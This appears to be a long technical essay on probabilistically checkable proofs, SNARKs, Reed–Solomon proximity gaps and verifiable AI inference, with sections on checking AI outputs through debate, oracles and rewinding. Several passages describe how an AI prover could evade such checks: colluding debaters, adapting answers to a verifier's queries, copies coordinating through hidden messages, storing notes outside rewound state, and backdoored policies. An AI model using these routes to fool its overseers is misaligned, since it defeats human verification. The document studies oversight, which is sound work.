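A PCP or an IOP is sound only if the prover cannot change a string after learning which positions the verifier will read. The prover could send the whole string in advance, but the verifier would then have to receive and store it. In 1992, Joe Kilian published a solution that uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value, for example 32 bytes.

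The prover hashes every entry of the string, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains, the root. The verifier names the positions it wants to read only after the prover has sent the root. For each position, the prover sends the entry and the neighbouring hashes along the path to the root, so that the verifier can recompute the root and compare it with the one it received. For a string of 2³⁰ entries, about a billion, a path contains 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

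To change an entry after sending the root, the prover would need two different inputs with the same hash. Such pairs exist, but for a good 32-byte hash function, nobody knows how to find one in much fewer than 2¹²⁸ steps. Soundness therefore holds only against provers who cannot break the hash function, while a PCP is sound against every prover. Researchers call these systems arguments instead of proofs, though they still call the transmitted data a proof.

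Silvio Micali removed the conversation by computing the verifier's random choices from hashes of what the prover has already sent, so the prover can send everything in one message. Such systems are called SNARKs, for "succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge". A dishonest prover can privately try one string after another until the computed choices suit it, so designers usually aim for about 128 bits of security, meaning that a successful attack should take around 2¹²⁸ attempts. The "proof size" of a SNARK counts only the roots, the opened entries and their paths, because the prover never sends the long string.

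The hash tree also takes time to compute. In one system, Guan and colleagues replaced it with rewinding the prover to an earlier saved state, which is possible if the prover is an AI model. This made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster.

### The conjectures about Reed–Solomon codes

The number of positions the prover has to open depends on δ, where the test must reject any table that differs from every codeword in more than a fraction δ of its entries. If a fraction δ of the entries are wrong, s random queries all miss the errors with probability (1 − δ)^s. For a code of rate 1/2, theorems had covered values of δ up to the Johnson radius, which is 1 − √½, or about 29%. At that value, 256 queries reduce the probability to 2⁻¹²⁸. At the theoretical limit of 50%, called capacity, 128 queries would be enough, and many designers assumed that they could go almost that far.

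Their assumption concerns the step that combines g and h into g + ζh. The possible results, one table for each ζ, form a line. Goyal and Guruswami (2025), in *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes*, describe a "proximity gap", where either every table on the line is within δ of a codeword or most are farther away. Without a gap, a prover could start from a table far from the code and have a good chance of ending up with one close to it.

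In November 2025, several papers showed that the assumption fails near capacity. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved conjectures behind FRI and three related tests. *Proximity Gaps* (Mohnblatt, 2025) estimated that using only parameters with proven security roughly doubles proof size and verification time, in line with the calculation above. Moving to the nearest parameters that are conjectured but not proven to be safe adds 2–3%. Neither change slows the prover much, because its work depends mainly on the rate of the code. The following April, *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (Kambiré, 2026) gave a detailed proof that for some codes the gap fails at a distance of order 1/log n below capacity.

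*Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the remaining questions, and the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, offered a prize for settling them. Nearly all hash-based SNARKs in production rely on proximity gaps, according to the Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026). Deployed systems aim for 128-bit security but fully achieve it only if the conjectures hold.

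Two theorems followed in September. *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* (Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave an algorithm that finds all the codewords near a given word, at any fixed distance below capacity. *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) extended that method to proximity gaps. For every fixed margin γ below capacity, the gap holds if the code is long enough and the field large enough. The earlier counterexamples don't contradict this, because their margin shrinks to zero as n grows.

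Jeronimo says his conversations with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro were crucial to the main results. Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi have since written simpler versions of both proofs in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (2026), so a serious undetected error is less likely.

The new theorem cannot yet justify the parameters of a deployed system. It bounds the probability of a bad choice of ζ by n^C/q, where q is the number of field elements and C depends on γ. For 128-bit security, q has to exceed 2¹²⁸ · n^C. If C were 10 and n about a million, the field would need more than 2³²⁸ elements. Jeronimo does not claim that the value of C is competitive or that the theorem gives a useful guarantee for a particular small code. The counterexamples may also matter at practical sizes even though their margin shrinks as n grows, since 1/log₂ n is still 5% when n is a million.

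### Proofs of general computation

Blockchains are a major use of these systems. One powerful computer processes a batch of transactions and proves that it did so correctly, so that smaller computers can check the proof instead of repeating the work. A zkEVM produces such proofs for programs running on Ethereum. George Kadianakis of the Ethereum Foundation, quoted in Brave New Coin's *Ethereum shifts focus from speed to security with new 2026 deadline*, considers it settled that zkEVMs can prove fast enough. He thinks the open question is whether they can "prove soundly enough".

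CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* reports that the foundation wants 128 bits of proven security with proofs of at most 300 kilobytes by the end of 2026, with 100 bits as an interim target. Brave New Coin adds that WHIR, a newer test for Reed–Solomon codes, makes proofs about 1.95 times smaller than older methods do at 128-bit security, a reduction that would nearly cancel the doubling Mohnblatt describes.

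### Proofs of neural-network inference

Inference means running a trained neural network on an input. These proof systems calculate in finite fields, so the prover first rounds the network's weights and intermediate values to a fixed number of bits. The proof is about this rounded version of the model. The table gives proving times from two studies of language models, which process text as word fragments called tokens.

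| Proof system and model | Tokens | Proving time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, GPT-2 Small | 16 | 104 s | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 Medium | 16 | 222 s | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 Large | 16 | 526 s | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| zkLLM, 7 billion parameters | 1,024 | 33.6 s | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |
| zkLLM, 7 billion parameters | 2,048 | 47.8 s | *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* |

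*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports DeepProve times for ordinary processors running 32 threads, while zkLLM used a graphics processor, so the times in the table do not show which system is faster. Going from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied DeepProve's proving time by only about 1.8.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) also timed the same model without a proof. Proving took 341 times as long as plain execution for 1,024 tokens and 249 times as long for 2,048, so the plain runs took about 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. These proving times exclude one-time setup. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took much longer, 388 seconds, to prove an entire inference of Llama-2-7B, a model of the same size. The proof was 183 kilobytes.

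The two studies' verification times differ even more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports 2.36 seconds and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* about 18 microseconds, so the two figures probably measure different work. If the longer figure is right, checking the proof takes more time than running the model did in the other study. A verifier with the weights and a suitable graphics processor could then check the result faster by running the model again. The proof is useful to someone who lacks the hardware, or who lacks the weights because the provider keeps them secret.

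Provers can reduce the waiting time by dividing the work. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the network separately, so many machines can work at once. Each layer's proof is a few kilobytes, and hashes of the values passed between layers link the proofs.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that requires less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in a hash tree, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and opens only the values along a path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, but the proof grows to about 3.4 megabytes when it includes the weights. Since no error-correcting code spreads the errors, the sample could miss a few altered values. The method relies instead on a separability assumption, roughly that a substituted model produces detectably different values.

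In all these systems, the provider proves that a particular model, given a particular input, produces a particular output. The verifier in *NanoZK*, for example, compares a commitment to the weights with the identity of the model that the provider announced. This protects a customer who pays for a large model from a provider who secretly runs a cheaper one. But if the large model answers that 17 × 24 is 398, the provider can still prove that the model gave this answer, although the product is 408. Proving that an answer is correct would require a claim about multiplication that doesn't involve the model.

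## What the guarantee covers, and common misreadings of it

The proofs in the previous section establish what a model computed. Someone who hopes to check AI outputs more generally may read too much into the PCP theorem. Each misreading below overlooks part of what the theorem states.

### The verifier reads a few bits of the proof but all of the claim

The number of queries stays constant however long the proof is, which suggests that a weak checker could check anything, even the work of a far more capable AI system. Kristen William Carlson comes close to this view in a US patent application, *System to Prove Safety of Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (2023), which is mainly about interactive proofs but includes PCPs as an extension. Humans act as the verifier and a more intelligent machine as the prover. The main use is to prove the machine safe, but Carlson adds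 that the weaker party could ask about any aspect of its world, including how to end war or poverty.

The application also depends on someone representing the property in a form that a proof method can handle. For safety, Carlson suggests assigning a prime number to each axiom and rule of the system controlling the machine. A behaviour then corresponds to a product of primes, and factoring the product is meant to show whether it derives from the rules. Ending war has no obvious representation of this kind.

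The theorem applies only to formal claims that have proofs of polynomial length, and the verifier must still read the whole claim, which may be longer than the proof. Take a 3SAT formula with a million variables and four million clauses. Each clause takes 63 bits, with 20 to name each of its three variables and three to mark negations, so the formula takes up about 31.5 megabytes. A satisfying assignment takes up 125 kilobytes. An ordinary verifier reads both the formula and the assignment. A PCP verifier would read a few bits of the rewritten proof instead of the assignment, which reduces the total reading by only about 125 kilobytes.

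When the prover is an AI system, the claim usually includes a whole computation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) treats an AI system as a prover claiming that a public computation D accepts its output x. The verifier needs both D and x. If D is a million-line program, someone also has to check that acceptance by D means what the user wants, and sampling the proof doesn't help with that.

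Many safety claims are also about every possible input. A single bad input disproves such a claim, but there may be no short proof that none exists. The PCP theorem can then help only if a prover has found a proof of manageable length.

### A true claim can pass with a damaged proof

Soundness concerns only strings offered as proofs of false claims. If the claim is true, the definition does not require the verifier to reject any string, including an incorrect proof. So if an AI system supplies a checkable proof and the verifier accepts it a hundred times in a row, it does not follow that the proof is right.

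It is easy to confuse finding an error in a proof with detecting a false claim. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* opens with the question of whether a reader could skim a proof and be confident of finding an error "if the proof was buggy", but its formal definition covers only false assertions. *The Aldous–Lyons Conjecture II* (2025), a paper on undecidability, likewise describes the verifier's task as distinguishing between two kinds of claim, not between good and bad proofs.

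The one-bit test for graph non-isomorphism gives a small example. Take two graphs on ten points that are not isomorphic and have no symmetries. The verifier reads one of 7,257,600 entries in the table, chosen with equal probability. If the prover gets one entry wrong, a million runs of the test still have an 87% chance of missing it. If 1% of the entries are wrong, a single run accepts with probability 99%. The verifier is right to accept in both cases, because the claim is true. The stronger constructions that Goldreich describes also reject strings far from every valid proof, but they would make little difference here, because a string with a few wrong bits is still close to a valid proof.

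Whether this matters depends on what the user wants. A pupil who cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets the correct value, 1/4. That is enough for someone who needs only the value, but reusing the method on other fractions will soon give a wrong answer.

The difference also matters when a prover claims to have found something. In an example from Chiesa and colleagues, a company keeps the structure of its drug candidate secret and formally claims that some molecule passes certain tests. Ordinary soundness protects the company's partner only if no such molecule exists. If one does, the definition allows the company to pass without having found it. Cryptographers therefore use a stronger property called knowledge soundness, which means that anyone who can convince the verifier with more than a small probability could also produce a valid certificate. Chiesa and colleagues build their protocol from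 an argument with this property.

### What the error probability describes

A verifier's error of 1% is the probability, over its coin tosses, that it accepts a given false claim. It does not mean that 99% of the claims it accepts are true, because that share also depends on how many of the submitted claims were true. The table assumes 10,000 claims, correct proofs of all the true ones, and a verifier that accepts each false claim with probability 1%.

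| True claims submitted | False claims submitted | False claims accepted, on average | False share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 100 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 99 | 50% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 100 | 100% |

Repeating the test on each claim remedies this. If a verifier with an error of one half runs thirty times on each claim, the chance that any of 9,900 false claims gets through is about one in 100,000.

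Carlson treats an error probability as a failure rate. The application describes a verifier that calls a test 100 times, "each with a different problem instance", which reduces the error from 50% to 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Carlson writes that this amounts to one failure in 100 years for a machine that takes one action per second. The arithmetic is wrong, because a failure rate of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ per action would mean one failure in about 4 × 10²² years.

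Another problem with the reasoning is that the error compounds only if all the calls test the same claim. Carlson may mean this, since the verifier in the graph test also sends a new random graph each time. But if the calls test 100 different claims and one of them is false, that one still passes with probability up to one half. Even when the error falls to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it measures the verifier's reliability, not the machine's. A verifier with that error could accept the true claim that a machine fails once a day.

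### A model that answers questions is not a fixed string

Soundness holds for every string, but the string must exist before the verifier tosses its coins. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* describes the prover as an oracle that prepares a table of answers to every possible question and "does not change its mind", even if the earlier questions suggest that a different answer would now be more convincing. Putting the verifier's questions to a language model in a conversation doesn't meet this condition, because the model's answers can depend on earlier questions even though its weights don't change.

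The guarantee covers only a proof that is fixed before the verifier chooses which bits to read. For example, the three equations a₁ + a₂ = 1, a₂ + a₃ = 1 and a₁ + a₃ = 1, modulo 2, have no common solution. A verifier picks one of them at random and reads the values of its two variables. Every fixed string breaks at least one equation, so it passes 20 independent runs with probability at most (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.03%. But a prover that answers the verifier's questions as they arrive can pass every run by giving 0 for the first variable and 1 for the second, whichever variables they are. In this small example, a verifier that kept a record would soon find two different values for the same variable. But a verifier that reads a few hundred positions of a billion-bit proof will almost never read the same position twice, so a record would rarely reveal a contradiction.

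A language model is like this second prover, because its answer to each question can depend on the conversation so far. The verifier could instead put each question to a separate copy of the model, with no shared memory and no other information about the test. Each answer would then depend only on the position asked about, so the answers would form a fixed table. An honest copy would have to work out the whole proof, or the relevant part of it, to report one bit. The copies must also be unable to coordinate. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites evidence that AI agents can hide coordination inside innocent-looking messages.

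The PCP guarantee doesn't apply if the prover can choose its answers after seeing the verifier's queries. In that case, the prover has to commit to the whole proof string before seeing the queries, for example with a hash tree, or the verifier has to use a protocol designed for provers that adapt, such as sum-check.

The verifier's random bits must also be unpredictable to the prover. A verifier that takes them from a seed the prover knows offers no more protection than one that always reads the same positions.

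### Easy checking does not make proofs easier to find

The PCP theorem's quick test for candidate proofs does not give an AI system a way to find proofs by trial and error. The theorem starts from a proof that someone already has, and converting a 3SAT assignment to the format the test needs takes longer than checking the assignment directly.

Faster checks would not make exhaustive search practical either. If each check became a million times faster, trying every assignment to 300 variables would still take as long as 2 × 10⁸⁴ of the old checks. *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* describes the underlying question as whether a computer can prove every theorem in time polynomial in the length of its shortest proof. This is equivalent to asking whether P equals NP, which the PCP theorem leaves open.

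A developer might use the verifier's acceptance probability as a score and train a system to raise it step by step. No string for a false claim scores above one half, so a polynomial-time method that always found a string scoring above one half for a true claim would decide an NP-complete problem. A score of one half or less is no evidence for a claim, because strings for false claims may score as high.

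### Worst-case hardness does not show that checking AI is infeasible

The opposite mistake is to conclude from the hardness results that nobody can check AI systems at all. Yao (2025) gives a strong version of this argument in *The Alignment Trap*. Yao treats an AI system as a policy, a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and argues that deciding whether a policy is safe on every input is coNP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when every assignment satisfies the formula. Yao concludes that such a check could take longer than the age of the universe for powerful AI.

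If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method gives the right answer for every policy, but some policies are easy to check. If refusing a request is always harmless, a policy that refuses every request is safe on every input, and a short look at its code is enough to establish this. Hardness-of-approximation results also don't rule out easy cases. The 7/8 threshold for MAX-3SAT applies to guarantees that cover every formula, but if every clause of a formula contains x₁, setting x₁ to true satisfies them all.

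Yao anticipates this objection and replies that capable systems search for edge cases, which turns every deployment into a worst case. This confuses a system's worst input with the systems whose safety is hardest to decide. A developer may well need a system to be safe on its worst input, but the hardness result is about the second. The policy that refuses everything is still easy to verify, however hard anyone searches for a bad input.

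The reply is stronger if a hostile party designs the system itself. Yao describes a policy with a backdoor that a verifier could find only by breaking a cryptographic function. A developer who accepts only systems that come with evidence of safety can still reject that policy.

Yao also extends the result to checks that tolerate some errors, but only if the tolerance is below the smallest nonzero error rate. For a formula with 40 variables, one bad assignment gives an error rate of about 9 × 10⁻¹³. The theorem therefore does not cover a tolerance of 10⁻⁹, which Yao expects society to demand of high-impact systems. At that tolerance, three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence, provided the system later receives inputs drawn in the same way. The concern about edge cases is justified here, because an adversary would choose the inputs differently.

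Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no certification procedure can be sound (never certifying a misaligned system), complete (never rejecting an aligned one) and fast when alignment has to hold over an unlimited range of inputs. Agarwal adds that a procedure can have any two of these properties. Existing tools can quickly certify some systems over a limited range of inputs but leave the rest uncertified.

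One of Agarwal's two supporting theorems also assumes that the verifier learns about a system only by testing it. In the paper's running example, a system outputs 1 for every number above a threshold θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Agarwal points out that tests outside the interval from 0.04 to 0.06 cannot distinguish an aligned system with θ = 0.04 from a misaligned one with θ = 0.06. But a single test at 0.05 distinguishes them, and a verifier that can read θ needs no tests.

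Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, studied how much an image must change before a neural network classifies it differently. They started from the ln n limit for set cover, which comes from the PCP theorem. For one measure of change, they proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate the smallest such change to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, this factor is about 9. They also found useful checks for the same problem.

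Yet their own algorithms compute a distance within which no change to the input can alter the network's answer. On small networks, the smallest change that did alter the answer was only two to three times this distance. The exact method used for comparison normally measures change differently, so this factor can't be compared directly with the theoretical limit. On networks with more than 10,000 neurons, the algorithms took tens of seconds on one processor core. Those networks are tiny compared with current language models, so these times don't show that language models are easy to check.

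Großmann surveys hardness results of this kind and concludes that they count against a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use, but do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly describes the safety of a fixed finite system as decidable, though intractable "in the worst case".

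These hardness results also concern a verifier that works alone. A developer who builds a system together with a proof of its safety spares the verifier from having to find one, just as a prover who supplies a satisfying assignment for a 3SAT formula spares the verifier the search. The results do not rule this out for any particular system.

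## When correctness depends on human judgement

All the claims considered so far have a formal definition. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes training a language model to draft laws or contracts, a task with no such definition. Whether a passage is fair or clear depends on how people read it. Paying experts to read a whole contract for each training example would cost too much, so a developer would like to ask them about a few passages and rely on a proof for the rest. The PCP theorem does not supply such a proof, because its constructions need the full code of the program that checks correctness, and nobody can write a human reader's judgement as code.

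### Judges, experiments and databases as oracles

Complexity theorists can still describe the task as a computation. A program goes through the contract, sends each passage to a judge as a string of bits, and accepts if every answer is "yes". The judge is an oracle because the program receives the answers but no information about how the judge reached them. Chiesa and colleagues give two other examples: a physician who answers questions about an employee's medical records, and a laboratory that measures how a molecule behaves. A large database, such as the web, can also be an oracle.

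Let ℓ be the number of questions the program asks the oracle. The prover, an AI system, claims that the program accepts. The verifier can also question the oracle, but the aim is for it to ask far fewer than ℓ questions. In most of this work the oracle is a fixed function, so it always gives the same answer to the same question.

### Where the construction breaks

The polynomial construction fails here because the verifier has no formula for the oracle, so it cannot turn the oracle into arithmetic and evaluate it at points of a finite field. Suppose the program contains a step O(s, t), where the bits s and t select one of four questions for the judge. If the verifier needs the value of O at (2, 7), it cannot ask the judge, because the only questions are 00, 01, 10 and 11.

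The natural candidate for this value is the low-degree extension of the judge's four answers:

Ô(s, t) = O(00)(1 − s)(1 − t) + O(01)(1 − s)t + O(10)s(1 − t) + O(11)st

At (2, 7) this equals 6·O(00) − 7·O(01) − 12·O(10) + 14·O(11). Each answer has a nonzero weight, so the verifier needs all four. The same is true at any point where no coordinate is 0 or 1, which includes most points in a large field. If a question takes 20 bits, one value of the extension depends on 1,048,576 human answers. The prover could report the value, but at the end of the sum-check protocol the verifier has to know it independently.

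The prover could instead write the judge's ℓ answers into the proof. The program then becomes an ordinary computation with those answers as extra input, and a PCP can show that it accepts them. But the PCP cannot show that the judge would give those answers. An error-correcting code does not help, because although the encodings of the true list and a false one would differ in many places, the verifier has no encoding of the true list to compare with the prover's.

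### When every answer matters

Suppose the program asks 10,000 questions and accepts if the number of "yes" answers is odd. Changing any one answer reverses the result, so a dishonest prover needs to falsify only one. Sampling helps little, as with a single wrong line in a long proof, because the verifier must ask 9,500 of the questions to have a 95% chance of finding the false answer. If the answers are as unpredictable as coin tosses, the verifier cannot work out any of them from the others, so it must ask all 10,000 questions to be certain of the result.

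*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) turned this example into a theorem about interactive proofs. Its oracle answers 0 or 1 for every string of bits, and the claim is that an odd number of n-bit strings get the answer 1. A computer with little memory can decide this by going through the strings and using one bit to record whether the count so far is odd. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, even with the oracle.

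However, an efficient verifier cannot confirm the claim. For n = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion strings, so if the verifier asks the oracle at most a million questions, there is a string that it asks about with probability below one in a million. Changing the oracle's answer for that string makes a true claim false. But a prover who behaves as before will still convince the verifier almost as often, because the verifier rarely asks about that string. The verifier must therefore be wrong about one of the two oracles.

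Chang and colleagues proved that for almost all oracles, interactive proofs do not cover PSPACE, even with several cooperating provers. "Almost all" means with probability 1 if a coin toss decides each of the oracle's answers. Without an oracle, IP equals PSPACE. This difference contradicted a hypothesis attributed to Charles Bennett and John Gill, that relations between complexity classes which hold for almost all oracles also hold without one. It is also a reason for caution in applying such results to human judges. Their answers follow patterns, so a negative result about random answers does not show that no method can work for them.

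Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the PCP theorem also becomes false when computations have black-box access to an oracle, citing Lance Fortnow's 1994 work and the theorem of Chang and colleagues. Chiesa and colleagues describe a computation that shows why. The oracle holds a table of random bits with 2^m rows and m columns. The claim is that some row contains only zeros, and the certificate is the m-bit label of that row. An ordinary verifier reads the label and queries the oracle for the m bits in the row.

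Every question to this oracle must include a row's label. Suppose m is 1,000 and a verifier reads only 100 bits of a rewritten proof. For each outcome of the verifier's coin flips, those 100 bits have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, so they can direct it to only a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. For nearly every possible position of the all-zero row, no proof string can make the verifier ask about that row with more than negligible probability. The number of proof bits the verifier reads must therefore grow with m, and since m can be any power of the claim's length, no constant number of bits is enough.

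Annalisa Barbara, Chiesa and Ziyi Guan used the same table in 2025 to rule out short arguments for all computations with a random oracle. Their result holds even if the prover and verifier exchange messages and the prover has limited computing time. Chiesa and colleagues compare the rows to molecules and the columns to tests, with a zero for each test passed.

Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, proved related results for several natural oracles. They were motivated by the work of proof-system designers, who often replace standard hash functions with ones whose internal arithmetic suits the proof. Chiesa and Liu regard their results as strong evidence that this tailoring is unavoidable for some functions. Designers cannot tailor a human judge in this way.

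### The relativization heuristic

The alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, drew a rule of thumb from results of this kind: a theorem about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes, meaning that it holds for every oracle. The team reasons that developers can ask people questions but cannot evaluate human judgement at points of a finite field.

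The team has no precise definition of a result that fails to relativize, and it would welcome an application that broke the rule, since methods that do not relativize are often stronger. The rule covers only cases where something like a human judges the answer. Other methods are available when a program can check it. Satisfying the rule is not enough, because an oracle represents human intuition and its limits but not the limits of what an AI system can work out.

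A guarantee for every oracle must also cover the random answers in the examples above, and no efficient method with a single untrusted prover can handle those. Researchers have therefore added a second prover or made assumptions about the computation or the oracle.

### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers before a verifier who only has to decide which is right. With two competing provers, the verifier can solve every problem in PSPACE, and this holds relative to any oracle.

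Debate can handle the odd-or-even example, which a single prover cannot. Suppose there are 1,048,576 questions. Alice claims that the number of "yes" answers is odd, and Bob claims that it is even. Alice must say whether the number is odd or even in each half of the list. If her claim about the whole list is false, her claim about at least one half is also false, and Bob names that half. They repeat the process with that half. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single answer, and the verifier puts that question to the judge. All the questions are ordinary ones, so nobody needs values at points of a field.

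In the 2018 proposal, the honest debater might need an exponential number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduced this with a "doubly-efficient" protocol. If the original computation takes T steps and uses S units of memory, each honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, and the verifier needs on the order of S log T. The verifier asks the oracle a constant number of questions, however long the computation is. They also proved a version for judges whose answers vary at random and formalized its main theorem in Lean.

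During training, the debaters predict what a human would answer, and only the verifier's questions go to real people. Once the system is in use, nobody consults a human, and users trust one model's output unless the other points out a flaw. The guarantee also requires that the models can write out reasoning that careful human readers could judge correctly given enough time.

Debate depends on a truthful opponent. If Alice's claim is false but Bob colludes with her, he can choose a half that she told the truth about. Every later step and the judge's answer to the last question will then support her. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) lists the assumptions that the two models have suitable incentives and equal abilities, and that at least one of them tells the truth. The last assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not hold when a flaw in an argument is hard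 to find. Guan and colleagues object that people need such oversight most when they do not know whether they can trust any model.

### Computations that tolerate some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues use a single prover and restrict the computation instead. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Changing an answer can also change later questions that depend on it, so the definition involves recomputing those questions before counting further changes.

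Suppose the prover claims the wrong output for a 5%-robust computation. Any list of answers that leads to this output must contain more than 5% wrong answers. A verifier who checks k random entries with the oracle finds no wrong answers with probability at most 0.95^k. Checking 59 entries therefore catches the prover with probability just over 95%, whether the list has ten thousand entries or ten billion.

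| Fraction of wrong answers | Samples for 95% detection | Samples for an error of 2⁻⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 78 |
| 5% | 59 | 541 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,759 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 27,713 |

Sampling works only if the prover cannot change the list afterwards and the list really leads to the claimed output. One of the protocols by Chen and colleagues ensures this in three steps:

1. The prover lists the program's questions and the oracle's answers, and commits to the list with a hash tree.
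2. The prover gives a short cryptographic argument that the program, with these answers, accepts.
3. The verifier picks random entries, the prover opens them, and the verifier puts those questions to the oracle.

The questions need checking as well as the answers. Otherwise a prover could replace "Is this clause fair to the tenant?" with "Does this clause mention the tenant?" and truthfully report "yes".

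This protocol needs on the order of 1/ε questions, but is secure only against provers who cannot break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a protocol that is sound against every prover. If later questions depend on earlier answers through d successive levels, it needs about d/ε questions, ignoring logarithmic factors and the cost of lowering the error. For ε = 5% and ten levels, it needs about 200 questions, compared with about 20 for the cryptographic protocol. The verifier's computing time includes a term that grows with εℓ, so for a fixed ε the protocol saves far more human answers than computing time.

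### Low-degree oracles and signed answers

A computation that is not robust can still be checked if its oracle has enough structure. Chen and colleagues consider an oracle that is itself a low-degree polynomial and can answer questions at any point of a field. The prover commits to one polynomial G that encodes the program's questions and another polynomial F that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point u and checks that F(u) equals the oracle's answer to G(u). If any recorded answer is wrong, F and the oracle's answers to G are different low-degree polynomials, which rarely agree at a random point by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, so one question to the oracle is enough.

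Any database has a low-degree extension, so the method can in principle cover the web. But someone the verifier trusts must compute the extension's values, and the value at a typical point depends on every entry. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. There is no known description of this kind for human judgement.

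Chiesa and colleagues instead trust the oracle's operator, who digitally signs each question and answer. Anyone with the operator's public key can check a signature, but only the operator can produce one. Checking that an answer is genuine is then an ordinary calculation, which a proof can include for every answer. This works even for the odd-or-even example, where one false answer changes the output.

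A physician or laboratory signs its own answers, and secure hardware could sign a database's. The signer sees every question, and the verifier has to trust it to sign only genuine answers and keep its key secret. Chiesa and colleagues developed the method mainly for privacy, since it lets the prover hide the medical records or the molecule's structure from the verifier. With spot-checks, by contrast, the verifier learns the sampled questions, and a question about a molecule can reveal its whole structure.

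Signatures save time for the verifier but not for the human judge. If a program needs 10,000 human judgements, a person has to make and sign all of them, whereas in debate a model can predict most of the answers. Signatures therefore suit measurements and databases better than expert reading, where the amount of human attention required was the original problem.

### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues return to robust computations, using the rewinding mentioned earlier instead of a hash tree. The AI model computes an encoded list of the oracle's answers, together with a record of the computation. Before each query, the verifier restores the model to its state just after this step, so its replies all come from a fixed string that it never sends.

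The protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the model can store notes somewhere the verifier does not rewind. The verifier must read the description of the computation once in advance. After that, its running time depends on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors, and no longer grows in proportion to the size of the computation.

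Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. In place of the human judge, they used a small classifier trained to identify a digit from only six nonzero pixels. It was correct on 59.4% of random six-pixel views. Given a view and a digit, the oracle returned whether the classifier would choose that digit. The computation queried the oracle on many random views of one image and accepted the digit if more than half of the answers were "yes".

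The number of views ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). The verifier's median number of questions stayed between 74 and 80, with an error of about 2⁻⁴⁰. This agrees with the table above, because median robustness was 30% to 32%. At the largest size, the verifier used about 840,000 times fewer questions than the computation.

The savings in time were smaller. At the largest size, the verifier took 1.9 milliseconds, while running the computation directly took about 16. Below about seven million views, the direct run was faster. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct run at the largest sizes. But the oracle's answers came from a precomputed table, and with a slower oracle, the verifier would start to save time at much smaller sizes.

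Guan and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They chose 50 images for which the computation with 256 views accepted the correct digit and had a robustness of at least 12.5%, so the results do not show how often ordinary images meet the condition. They also note that a verifier could estimate this majority without a prover by asking about roughly the same number of random views. The protocol becomes necessary when a program processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the test programs did neither. The measurements also leave out the time needed to save and restore a real model.

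### How robust is human judgement?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judges. People make mistakes, so a result that changes with a few of their answers does not mean much. Where a task isn't robust, they suggest adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

Contracts are a difficult case for this argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention companies and governments that lost millions because of a misplaced comma. If a contract has 10,000 passages and all of them must be right, one false answer can change the verdict, so the computation cannot be even 0.01%-robust.

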